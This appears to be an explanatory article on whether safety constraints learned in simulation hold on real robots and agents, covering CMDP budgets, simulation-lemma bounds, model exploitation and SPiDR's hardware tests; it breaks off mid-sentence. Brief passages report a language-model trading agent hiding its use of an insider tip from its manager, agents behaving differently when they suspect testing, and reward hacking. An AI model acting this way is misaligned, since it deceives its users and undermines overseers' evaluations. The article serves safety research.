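# Do Safety Properties Learned in Simulation Hold in Reality?

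## What does it mean for safety to transfer from simulation to reality?

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk in a physics simulator, with a limit on how often its leg joints could move close to the ends of their range. One of the resulting controllers stayed within that limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robot.

Engineers train robots in simulation because it is cheap and fast, and because falls there don't damage hardware. Current simulators run thousands of virtual robots at once on graphics processors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) credits this with much of the recent progress in walking robots, object handling and drone racing, where simulator-trained controllers have beaten human champions. Developers of language-model agents do something similar with artificial tools, websites and users. In both fields,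 a system can make dangerous mistakes in simulation and learn to avoid them there, but it is much less certain that the system will keep avoiding them in the real world.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A rollout is one run of a policy through an environment. At each step, the environment returns a reward, which scores progress on the task, and in safety work also a cost, which scores unsafe events. Both are numbers. The walking robot received reward for following commanded speeds and turns, and a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range.

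The environment may be real or artificial. A simulator is a program that people write from known physics or rules to imitate a real environment. A world model is a neural network trained on data to predict what the environment does next. When a world model supplies each next state, the run is called an imagined rollout.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, combines reward and cost in one problem. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule p that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, a cost function c, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy π that

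maximises J(π, p) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π, p) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over rollouts and d is the budget, the most expected total cost allowed. Because cost is tracked separately from reward, the designer need not decide how many metres of progress would offset a collision. However, the discount affects safety by giving later collisions less weight. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than a hundredth of what the same collision adds at the start.

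Training happens under the simulator's dynamics p. The world has its own dynamics, p⋆, which nobody can write down in full. A policy that satisfies C(π, p) ≤ d in simulation transfers safely if it also satisfies

C(π, p⋆) ≤ d.

As and colleagues study the demanding "zero-shot" version, in which the inequality must hold on first deployment, with no practice in the real environment.

Safe transfer does not require a perfect simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap (or sim-to-real gap), the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the absolute difference between one policy's scores in each. A robust policy can perform well in reality even if its simulator was inaccurate. Safety depends on whether the policy's cost stays within budget in reality. With a budget of 10, a policy whose cost doubles from 2 in simulation to 4 on hardware has transferred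 safely. A smaller increase, from 9.9 to 10.1, would exceed the budget and make the transfer unsafe.

### Budgets, hard limits and dispositions

The CMDP budget limits an average, but much of what people mean by safety is stricter. Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 0.1 collisions per run on average, with no discounting. A policy that collides once in every ten runs meets this budget but breaks a rule that the robot must never hit anything.

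Averages also don't show how harm is spread across runs. A second policy might have no collisions in 99 of 100 runs, then jam against a shelf and strike it ten times in the remaining one. It also averages 0.1 collisions per run, but its chance of any collision in a run is 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first policy. A customer who requires a collision probability below 5 percent should accept the second policy and reject the first, but a budget on average collisions would accept or reject both. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) explains that a limit on expected total cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, although meeting the cost limit can guarantee the probability limit if the cost is chosen suitably.

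That implication holds because the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, an inequality given in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). A budget of 0.01 expected collisions therefore caps the chance of a collision at 1 percent. The cap reaches zero only when the budget does, and a zero budget is hard to train with. When As and colleagues tried one on a remote-controlled race car, their algorithm did not converge to a policy that met it. Wachi and colleagues put constraints that must hold with probability 1 in a separate family, and note that policies under them tend to be safer and to earn less reward.

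Language-model agents introduce a kind of safety that fits neither form well. A developer wants an agent to have a disposition, or a tendency across circumstances, not to deceive its user, even in situations the developer never thought of. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines deception as an attempt by one agent to mislead another with untrue information, and distinguishes the capacity to deceive from the propensity to do so. The capacity is well established, since models deceive when told to. Evidence about propensity comes from test scenarios. In one, a model managing a stock portfolio under pressure for better results received an insider tip, and sometimes hid its use of the tip when a manager asked for a report.

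No sensor can detect deception directly, so someone has to judge what the agent was trying to make the other party believe. The deception rate they measure depends heavily on the scenarios they choose. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats it as established that models can deceive strategically, but leaves open the question of when they will. General ability doesn't predict this well. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, Claude models deceived more under inducement than GPT models of similar coding ability.

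A safe disposition transfers if an agent that shows it in simulation also shows it in real use. Transfer can fail even when the simulation closely matches reality, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use.

### Training, acting and testing

The consequences of a simulation error depend on what the simulation is for. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes three uses of a learned model, and the same division works for hand-written simulators.

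In training, rollouts in the simulator or world model shape the policy. The policy can keep biases from these rollouts even if the robot no longer uses the simulator or model once deployed. For example, a walking policy trained on simulated floors with too much grip will keep placing its feet as if real floors had that much grip.

The robot can keep using the model at run time. A planner uses it to compare sequences of actions before choosing one. A safety filter uses it to check each proposed action and replace any that the model predicts will lead to failure. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) describes a common design. The engineer defines a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For each proposed action, the filter finds the nearest action for which the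 model predicts that h will fall no faster than a set rate, which shrinks to zero as h does. The robot can therefore approach the edge quickly from far away but only slowly from close by. It never crosses the edge if the model is right, but if the model has the braking distance wrong, the filter can approve an action that takes the robot over.

A filter also serves a different purpose from a budget. Mestres and colleagues point out that a filter can guarantee that the combined system is safe without finding the best policy under a constraint. Their own method acts on the policy itself during training.

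In testing, simulation produces evidence about a finished system, and an error in that evidence can lead people to release it when they should have held it back. Such tests are often partly physical. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) mentions real vehicles that interact with virtual traffic and real control units that process simulated sensor data.

Using the same world model to train and evaluate a policy is a problem because the policy can adapt to the model's mistakes during training. A good score in that model then reveals little about those mistakes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used to train a policy cannot by itself certify it.

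### Where a simulation can differ from the world

In the setup used by As and colleagues, the simulated and real environments differ only in dynamics, while states, actions, cost function and starting conditions are identical. This keeps the mathematics tractable, but real deployments differ from simulation in more ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the differences into observations, actions, transitions (that is, dynamics) and rewards, and argue that this scheme, long used in robotics, applies equally to language-model agents. For safety, the rewards category has to include cost labels.

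**Observations.** Many simulators add random noise of fixed size to their sensor readings, but real noise varies with temperature, motion and lighting, and real depth cameras lose data around the edges of objects. For software agents, Liu and colleagues cite tests in which users wrote in Chinese to agents whose tools expected English values. The agents often chose the right tool but filled in the values in Chinese. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 percent with English requests to 28.5 percent with Chinese ones.

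**Available actions.** Most simulators model a motor as delivering exactly the requested force, instantly. A real motor lags, has dead zones, and has protective electronics that cap its current. The equivalent for a software agent is being trained with a few clearly distinct tools and then deployed with dozens that overlap.

**Dynamics** can differ between simulation and reality. The simulator in which As and colleagues trained their race car leaves out the interaction between tyre and ground, and a driving policy is unlikely to learn to avoid skids that its simulator does not reproduce. The same problem arises in software when real calls time out or return half a file, but calls in the training environment always returned complete results promptly.

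**Cost labels.** A simulator can record every contact between two objects because it computes them. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that rewards and stopping rules often rely on such privileged information, which a real robot lacks. Simulated labels can also be wrong, since simulators commonly replace detailed shapes with boxes or spheres and check for contact only at intervals. As and colleagues avoided most of this problem on the walking robot by basing its cost on joint angles, which the hardware measures accurately, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the overrun on the real robot. In office software, a simulated task may record whether the agent completed a purchase but ignore the hidden fee it paid.

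These differences compound because a delayed action changes the next state, which changes the next observation, and harm can appear several steps after the error that caused it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the synthetic environments in which developers train and test language-model agents tend to be easier and less varied than real work, so an agent can score well by fitting a narrow set of patterns.

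### Why the task can transfer when safety does not

The structure of the CMDP gives a reason to doubt that a robot is safe on hardware just because it still does its job there. Where caution reduces reward, the best policy in simulation uses its whole cost budget, walking as fast or cutting corners as closely as the limit d permits, which leaves no margin for error. A small error in the simulator that makes the real robot only slightly slower can also push its cost above d.

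Reward and cost also respond to different parts of the behaviour. The walking robot's reward depended on the overall motion of its body, while its cost depended on single joints briefly entering a forbidden range. Legs that swing a little too wide can therefore incur a cost while still carrying the body at the commanded speed. Feedback can also help the robot correct its speed at the next step, but it can't undo the cost of a joint having entered the forbidden range.

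The hardware results for the walking robot fit this account. The controller that As and colleagues trained by domain randomisation (training across many simulators with varied physical parameters) broke its budget, while the one they trained by their own more cautious method kept to it. Both lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to hardware, so the reward alone would have given no reason to prefer one to the other.

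Safety and task performance sometimes fail together. On the race car, the controller trained by domain randomisation often overshot its target, so it did worse at the task as well as breaking the constraint. The more cautious controller drove slower and scored higher. In that case, a fall in task performance would have given some warning. Profit gives no such warning in the stock-trading scenario, because an insider trade can be very profitable and the profit is the same whether or not the agent tells its manager how it was made.

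## How does a small modelling error become a broken constraint?

A small error in a simulator can push a policy over its safety budget because the error adds up over the many steps of a run. Training makes this more likely because it tends to leave policies no margin and to favour those whose use of that budget the simulator underestimates.

### How errors add up over a run

The main result about accumulation is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how agents explore. It limits how far a policy's expected cost in reality can lie from its expected cost in simulation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a version for safety costs, which implies that

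C(π, p⋆) ≤ C(π, p) + c_max/(1 − γ) × ( ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ) ).

As before, p stands for the simulator's dynamics and p⋆ for the world's. The largest possible cost in one step is c_max. The errors ε₀ and ε_T are total variation distances. A total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's probability in simulation and its probability in reality. If a stumble has a probability of 2 percent in simulation and 5 percent in reality, and the only other outcome is staying upright, the distance is 0.03.

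ε₀ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of starting states. ε_T is the average distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state. The average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation, and earlier steps weigh more. The formula assumes that the same state and action cost the same in both environments.

The proof replaces real steps with simulated ones, one at a time. The first run begins in a simulated starting state and follows the real dynamics throughout. In the second, the simulator generates the first step and the real dynamics generate the rest. Each later run has one more simulated step, until the whole run is simulated. The changes in cost from these replacements add up to the total gap between real and simulated cost.

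Each swap has a limited effect on the expected cost. Before the swapped step, both versions of the run follow the simulator, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. After it, both follow reality. The swap therefore matters only if it sends the robot to states with different future costs. A future cost is between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), the discounted total of incurring the maximum cost at every step. If the two predictions for the swapped step are a distance x apart, the swap at worst moves a share x of the probability from a state with no future cost to a state with the maximum. This changes the expected cost by x × c_max/(1 − γ), multiplied by γ for each step up to that point.

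Over all steps, these changes add up to at most c_max/(1 − γ) × γε_T/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, a wrong starting distribution adds at most ε₀ × c_max/(1 − γ). The formula is the sum of these two terms.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count towards the discounted total. It equals 100 when γ = 0.99. The formula multiplies ε_T by this horizon twice, once because every step is a new chance for an error, and once because each error can raise the cost of all later steps. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and an engineer wants to guarantee that the total exceeds its simulated value by at most 1. Then ε_T must stay below about one in ten thousand at γ = 0.99, and below about one in a million at γ = 0.999.

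### A robot that falls once in a thousand steps

Suppose a simulated robot never falls, but the real one falls with probability 0.001 at each step. After a fall, it stays down and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Both robots start upright, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Let V be the expected discounted cost of an upright real robot. It pays nothing now. One step later it has either fallen, with a future cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, or it is still upright and faces V again. So

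V = 0.99 × (0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × V),

which gives V ≈ 9.0. The simulated cost is 0. In the lemma, ε₀ = 0 and ε_T = 0.001, so the real cost can be at most 100 × (0.99 × 0.001/0.01) = 9.9. With a budget of 5, the policy would seem perfectly safe in simulation and would nearly double the budget in reality.

This error would be hard to notice. The simulator predicts the next state correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and a real run of 100 steps ends without a fall nine times in ten. An engineer who watches ten such runs has a 37 percent chance of seeing no falls.

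The real cost comes close to the bound because the fall is permanent. If the robot always got up after one step, its expected cost would be only about 0.1, but the error per step and the bound would stay the same. The lemma doesn't depend on whether a robot can recover, so it can overstate the danger by a factor of a hundred. Tangri and Calliess note that the gap uses up a safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that real cost is higher than simulated cost. If the simulator exaggerates falls, the error lowers reward but doesn't push cost over the limit.

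Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest bound that holds in every case. The usual proof lets a fresh share of the probability go wrong at each step, even after most of it has already gone wrong, as though a fallen robot could fall again. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which simulation and reality still agree. If δ is the largest total variation distance for any state, that share is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. For costs between 0 and 1, the gap between real and simulated cost is then at most

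1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For the falling robot, the newer formula gives 9.0, which matches the real cost because the worst case in the proof has the same structure. The improvement is larger for poor simulators. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the older formula allows a gap of 495, although no total cost can exceed 100, while the newer one gives 83.

Lobel and Parr also cover wrong reward labels, and their result applies equally to costs. In the older formula, a labelling error of up to e per step adds at most e/(1 − γ). The horizon multiplies this error only once because a wrong label miscounts one step, whereas a wrong transition can change every step that follows.

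The bound is already as tight as possible, so better analysis won't make a given simulator more trustworthy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how engineers train simulators.

Total variation is a poor measure for simulators that predict one exact next state. The distance is 1 whether a simulator places a foot a millimetre or a metre from its real position. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) therefore measures how far apart the predicted and real states are. Its bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_f limits how much one step can magnify a difference in state or action, and L_π limits how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. At γ = 0.99, differences may grow by only about 1 percent per step. A robot whose feet strike the ground is unlikely to meet this condition. The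 training method of As and colleagues uses a penalty based on a related bound, which requires a limit on how quickly the real future cost changes between nearby states, and engineers don't know that limit in advance.

### Why the best policy has no margin

The falling robot's simulator left out a danger entirely. Much smaller errors are enough to break a constraint when the best policy uses its whole budget, as it usually does.

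To see why, suppose policy A has a simulated cost of 4 against a budget of 5, and a riskier policy B earns more reward at a cost of 8. Before each run, an agent could choose B with probability 0.25 and A otherwise. Its expected cost would be 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, still within budget, and it would earn more than A on average, so A cannot be the best choice. The same argument rules out any policy with unused budget, unless no other policy earns more. In that case the constraint changes nothing, and the policy's cost may be well below the budget.

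In an example from As and colleagues, an arbitrarily small modelling error causes an agent to exceed its cost budget. The agent chooses one of two actions, then enters one of two states and stays there permanently. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives no reward or cost. In simulation, the first action leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε and the second with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The budget equals the simulated cost of the first action, so that action exceeds the budget in reality.

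In simulation, the first action is the better choice because it earns more reward and just meets the budget. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 50.49, but the first action's real cost is 51.48. The second action would have met the budget in reality. Domain randomisation doesn't help in this example because every simulator in the training set has the same error.

The overrun in this example is 99ε, so it shrinks along with the error. Whether a small overrun matters depends on how strictly people treat the budget. If the budget is a legal or physical limit, any overrun is a failure. Rewards have no such threshold. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in a model falls short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the model's value error, so a slightly wrong model leads to only a small loss of reward.

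*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) calculates how many more samples an agent needs when its policy must strictly satisfy a constraint. The agent learns a model from samples of the true dynamics, then looks for a policy whose expected reward is within ε of optimal. If the policy may also exceed its constraint by ε, the agent needs about as many samples as it would with no constraint. With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, that number grows as SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). If the policy must not exceed the constraint at all, the number grows as SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. No method can do substantially better.

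The new quantity ζ is the Slater constant, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines for costs as the budget minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. It measures how much safety margin the task allows. At γ = 0.99, strict compliance requires about 100 times as many samples as approximate compliance when ζ = 10, and about 10,000 times as many when ζ = 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

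Vaswani and colleagues achieve strict compliance by tightening the constraint inside the model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) does the same for tasks without discounting. If the constraint is a budget d on costs, this means training with a smaller budget d′. By the simulation lemma, a policy that meets d′ in simulation will meet d in reality if d − d′ is at least as large as the gap between the two environments.

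This remedy can't guarantee safety for the falling robot, because the bound of 9.9 exceeds the budget of 5 and no simulated budget is small enough to make up the difference. The sample counts also apply only to models that improve as data comes in. Running a hand-written simulator for longer doesn't correct the wrong friction coefficient in its code.

### How selection favours errors

Choosing among policies by their estimated cost can also lead to a broken constraint, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose an engineer has 100 policies, all with a real cost of 6, and a budget of 5. Each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 16 of the policies will have an estimate of 5 or less and appear safe, although all 100 exceed the budget.

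These 16 pass only because their errors are favourable. Their errors average about 1.5, which lowers their average estimated cost to about 4.5 and makes them seem to have some margin. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be near 3.5. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) does the same calculation for systems that repeatedly accept apparent improvements to themselves. When a system accepts a change that is actually harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the measured benefit is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

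Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. An estimate can be unbiased for every option and still be optimistic for the option chosen because of it. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), modern methods make the problem much worse because they optimise complex policies that depend on many details of each case.

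The example is extreme because none of its policies are safe. If ten of the 100 policies were safe, with a real cost of 4, about eight of those would pass, along with about 14 unsafe ones, so nearly two thirds of the passing policies would be unsafe. If half of the 100 were safe, that share would fall to about 16 percent. A passing result is therefore stronger evidence of safety when more of the policies were safe to begin with.

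A second estimate would catch most of the mistakes if its errors were independent of the first estimate's. Of the 16 unsafe policies in the first example, only two or three would pass again. But a policy that passed because the simulator's floor has too much grip will pass again on the same floor.

Real trials have independent errors, but there are often too few trials. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes this problem in research on matching refugees to places. About 30,000 observations were enough to build a reasonable predictive model, but checks that did not rely on the model were too noisy to confirm or refute the gains it promised. The model's precise but biased estimate then looks more convincing than the noisy, unbiased one from the checks. Similarly, ten real runs without a fall are too few for an engineer to confirm a low fall rate predicted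 in simulation.

### When a policy exploits its model

Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes a policy to improve its simulated score, rather than choosing from a fixed list of 100 policies. As the policy changes, so do the states it visits. The average error ε_T depends on those states, so it can grow during training. An engineer who measured a small error for an early policy can't assume that the final policy's error is also small.

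*RENEW* (2026) describes the resulting failure, known as model exploitation, in which a policy finds transitions that its learned model gets wrong and uses them to collect returns that don't exist in the real environment. The "World Models" experiment that Ha and Schmidhuber published in 2018 is a well-known early case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the failure a formal definition. A model p is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

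J(π, p⋆) > J(π′, p⋆) but J(π′, p) > J(π, p).

π earns more reward in reality, but π′ earns more in the model. The definition depends only on the order of the policies, not on how accurate the predicted scores are.

An inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. In the paper's three-state example, policies differ only in how often they choose one of two actions. Blending the true dynamics with 30 percent pure randomness changes the next-state probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.14, which is 140 times the error in the falling robot's simulator. The blended model still ranks all of these policies correctly.

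With richer sets of policies, a model rarely avoids such reversals. The paper's main theorem covers any set that contains at least one policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model can avoid reversing any pair only if it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or if either the model or reality gives every policy the same score. The theorem therefore rules out a model that only sometimes ties two policies when one is better in reality, and never ranks the worse one higher.

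The reason involves the score's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the score fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings, each measured in small units. In reality, raising the first by one unit adds 1 to the score, and changing the second has no effect. In the model, raising the first by one unit also adds 1, but raising the second by one unit adds 0.5. Lowering the first by 0.2 units and raising the second by one unit therefore reduces the real score by 0.2 but increases the modelled score by 0.3, so the policies before and after this change form a reversed pair.

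Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients differ in direction, even slightly, so ruling it out requires them to agree at every point. The score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for functions of this kind, agreement in one small region implies the same ranking everywhere.

The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies close to the best achievable score, or only those that almost always choose the same action in a given state, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

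This result doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as five saved versions of one policy. Whether a modelling error can change the order of policies on such a list depends on the case. In the paper's example of three policies, one earns a reward in every state, one never earns any, and one earns it in only one of two states. No error in the dynamics can change their order. It is still unknown which tasks and finite lists allow a model to differ from reality without reversing the order of any pair.

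This definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, in which the dynamics are right but the reward function is a flawed stand-in for what the designer wants. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but not vice versa. For instance, if the reward depends only on the chosen action, errors in the dynamics can't reverse the ranking of two policies that ignore the state, but a flawed reward function can.

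### The safe horizon

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also defines exploitability with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses a pair of policies and the difference between them exceeds ε both in reality and in the model.

Such a reversal requires large errors. If π is better by more than ε in reality and π′ is better by more than ε in the model, then the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one of the two errors must therefore exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's formula gives the largest possible error, so if that is no greater than ε, no reversal of this size can occur. Solving for the effective horizon gives

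H = ( (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here δ is again the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and reality. As long as 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than H, the model cannot reverse any two policies by more than ε.

With a model error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the square root is √4000 ≈ 63.2, and H = (2 + 63.2)/2 ≈ 33 steps. The largest possible total reward over that horizon is also about 33, so the tolerance is 3 percent of it. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 32 steps. Planning ten times as far takes a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. At the same tolerance, an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101.

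The falling robot's discount factor, γ = 0.99, gives a horizon of 100 steps, about three times the safe horizon for its simulator. An engineer could lower γ to about 0.97 to stay within the limit, but a collision at step 100 would then count about 4 percent as much as an immediate one, down from 37 percent. The shorter horizon protects the ranking of policies partly by giving less weight to later harm.

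The formula also requires the largest error over all states and actions, including states that no sensible policy would visit. Nobody can measure this error directly on a physical robot.

### What a reversed ranking means for a budget

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows only that a reversed pair exists, although the title suggests that a policy trained in a flawed model will fail in reality. In the example with two settings, training that follows the model's gradient raises the first setting by 1 for every 0.5 it adds to the second, which also improves the real score. Problems start when the real score is near its peak but the modelled score can still rise, because the gains from further training then exist only in the model.

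Many reversals are also harmless. In the three-state example, where no total reward can exceed 10, one flawed model produces reversals of up to about 0.3 and another of up to about 2. The paper says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns in practice. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that an agent choosing among candidate actions by simulating their outcomes will pick the best one if its real advantage exceeds twice the largest error in the estimated values. For a task with a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, the part of this error that comes from the dynamics grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, because a wrong step can spoil only that one score.

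There is also some experimental evidence that exploitation can be mild. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that uses a learned model to improve its actions. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the planner benefits from planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. This result covers reward on one simulated task, and a model with a small average error in reward could still be seriously wrong about a rare accident.

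The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. The paper leaves continuous problems to future work, so its theorem doesn't show whether the same result holds for most robots.

The theorem's main limitation for safety budgets is that it is about rankings. Suppose a simulator halves the cost of every policy. It ranks the policies correctly by cost, but a policy with a simulated cost of 5 has a real cost of 10 and breaks a budget of 5. Conversely, a simulator might rank two policies with real costs of 1.0 and 1.1 in the wrong order, and both would still be well within the budget.

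The theorem also holds when cost replaces reward, so it applies directly to comparing policies by safety. If a simulator doesn't rank policies by cost exactly as reality does, some policy will look safer in simulation than another that is actually less dangerous. That matters to a team using simulation to choose which of two controllers to deploy. But to decide whether either controller stays within its budget, the team needs to know how far real cost can exceed simulated cost, and even a perfect ranking doesn't provide that number.

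## Do constraints met in physics simulators hold on real robots?

Only hardware tests can show how far a policy's real cost exceeds its simulated cost, and few published experiments have measured this. One experiment, by As and colleagues, measured it on two robots. It compared domain randomisation, the standard way to prepare a simulator-trained policy for a real machine, with a more cautious version of the same training.

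### Training across many simulators

Engineers rarely know a robot's exact mass, joint friction or motor strength, so domain randomisation trains the policy on many possible values. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter and draws random combinations, each of which defines a slightly different simulator. The training algorithm runs the policy in all of these simulators, usually in parallel, and adjusts it to raise its average reward. A policy that earns a high average reward works across most of the range.

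Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained a simulated four-legged robot while randomly varying the floor's friction between 0.4 and 1.5, the robot's mass between 60 and 150 percent of normal, and its motors' torque limit between 15 and 25 newton metres. This randomisation alone was not enough for the policies to transfer successfully to simulators that differed in other ways.

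If the parameter ranges are too narrow, they may not include the real robot's values. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Sim2Real Learning* (2025) notes that badly tuned ranges can also make a policy too cautious to perform well, and proposes estimating the robot's physical parameters instead.

Adding a safety budget to domain randomisation is simple. Let ξ stand for one combination of parameters and p_ξ for the simulator it defines. The agent looks for the policy π that

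maximises E_ξ[ J(π, p_ξ) ] subject to E_ξ[ C(π, p_ξ) ] ≤ d,

where E_ξ is the average over the randomised simulators.

This constraint limits the average cost, so low costs in some simulators can offset high costs in others. Suppose a policy trains on ten simulated floors with a budget of 5. Its cost is 2 on nine of them and 32 on the tenth, which is slippery. The average is 5, so the policy meets the constraint. If the real floor is like the tenth, the real cost is more than six times the budget, even though training included that floor.

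An engineer could instead require the policy to meet the budget on every floor. Robust reinforcement learning does this by optimising for the worst case, but As and colleagues note that it usually requires large changes to the training software. Robust training also can't correct an error that all the simulators share.

Varying the training simulator more widely doesn't necessarily help either. As et al. trained a simulated race car in a model without tyre forces, then tested it in a second simulator that included them. During training they varied a parameter that controls how fast the car can drive, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9, but the tyres couldn't skid at any of these values. Even with the widest range, the policy exceeded its budget in the second simulator.

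### Adding a cost where predictions differ

The method that As and colleagues propose, SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), changes only the cost that the policy receives during training. It replaces the original cost c with

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a).

Here v measures how much the randomised simulators differ in their predictions, and λ is a weight that the engineer chooses.

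At each step, the policy acts in one randomised simulator. Another n simulators start from the same state, apply the same action and predict the next state. SPiDR calculates the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds them up to get v. The rollout then continues in the original simulator. Any algorithm that solves CMDPs can use the new cost, with the budget unchanged.

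For example, suppose four simulators predict a robot's forward speed after its next step. On easy ground they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, which gives a variance of 0.005. During a sharp turn they predict 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, which gives a variance of 0.34. The average prediction is 1.0 in both cases, but with λ = 1 the turn adds 68 times as much cost. To stay within budget, the policy must make fewer such turns or reduce its cost elsewhere.

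This is more selective than training with a smaller budget, which adds the same extra caution whether or not the simulator is reliable. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the predictions differed most when the pole was almost upright and the cart pushed hard, where a small difference determines which way the pole falls. In the walking robot's simulated runs, peaks in v coincided with stumbles and flips.

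The extra predictions add little computing time. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight additional simulators were enough to keep the policy within budget, and using 32 slowed training only slightly.

### The race car and the walking robot

The race car had to drive to a goal without hitting any of three obstacles. Each step in a collision incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside a rectangular arena incurred a cost of 1. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a car that hits an obstacle 20 percent faster than its simulator predicted incurs a 44 percent higher cost.

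The walking robot was a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged machine. As and colleagues based its cost on joint limits because excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other, which can cause falls or serious damage. The cost therefore measures motion that could lead to an accident, and a policy can exceed the budget without having one.

Each policy was tested in five real trials on the car or ten on the Go1. On both machines, domain randomisation stayed within the constraint budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both. According to labels on the plotted results, domain randomisation's real constraint cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1. Because SPiDR met the budget, domain randomisation's cost was at most these multiples of the budget, and probably less.

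The Go1 result held with two common reinforcement learning algorithms. As and colleagues first used SAC, then repeated the experiment with PPO, which is especially popular in robotics. With PPO, domain randomisation again met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR met it on the robot.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU, a robust method from earlier research. On the Go1, it followed its commands in only 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison is not entirely fair, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings. They acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

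On the car, the simpler remedy of training with a smaller budget reduced the real cost at budgets of both 7.5 and 0, but not enough to meet the original limit. The result for 0 is partly due to the training algorithm's difficulty with zero budgets.

### What the theorem requires

As and colleagues prove that SPiDR is safe if its added cost is large enough. Earlier work had guaranteed safe transfer only when the new environment preserved the dynamics relevant to safety, according to Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. SPiDR's theorem allows those dynamics to differ, provided that the added cost for every state and action is at least

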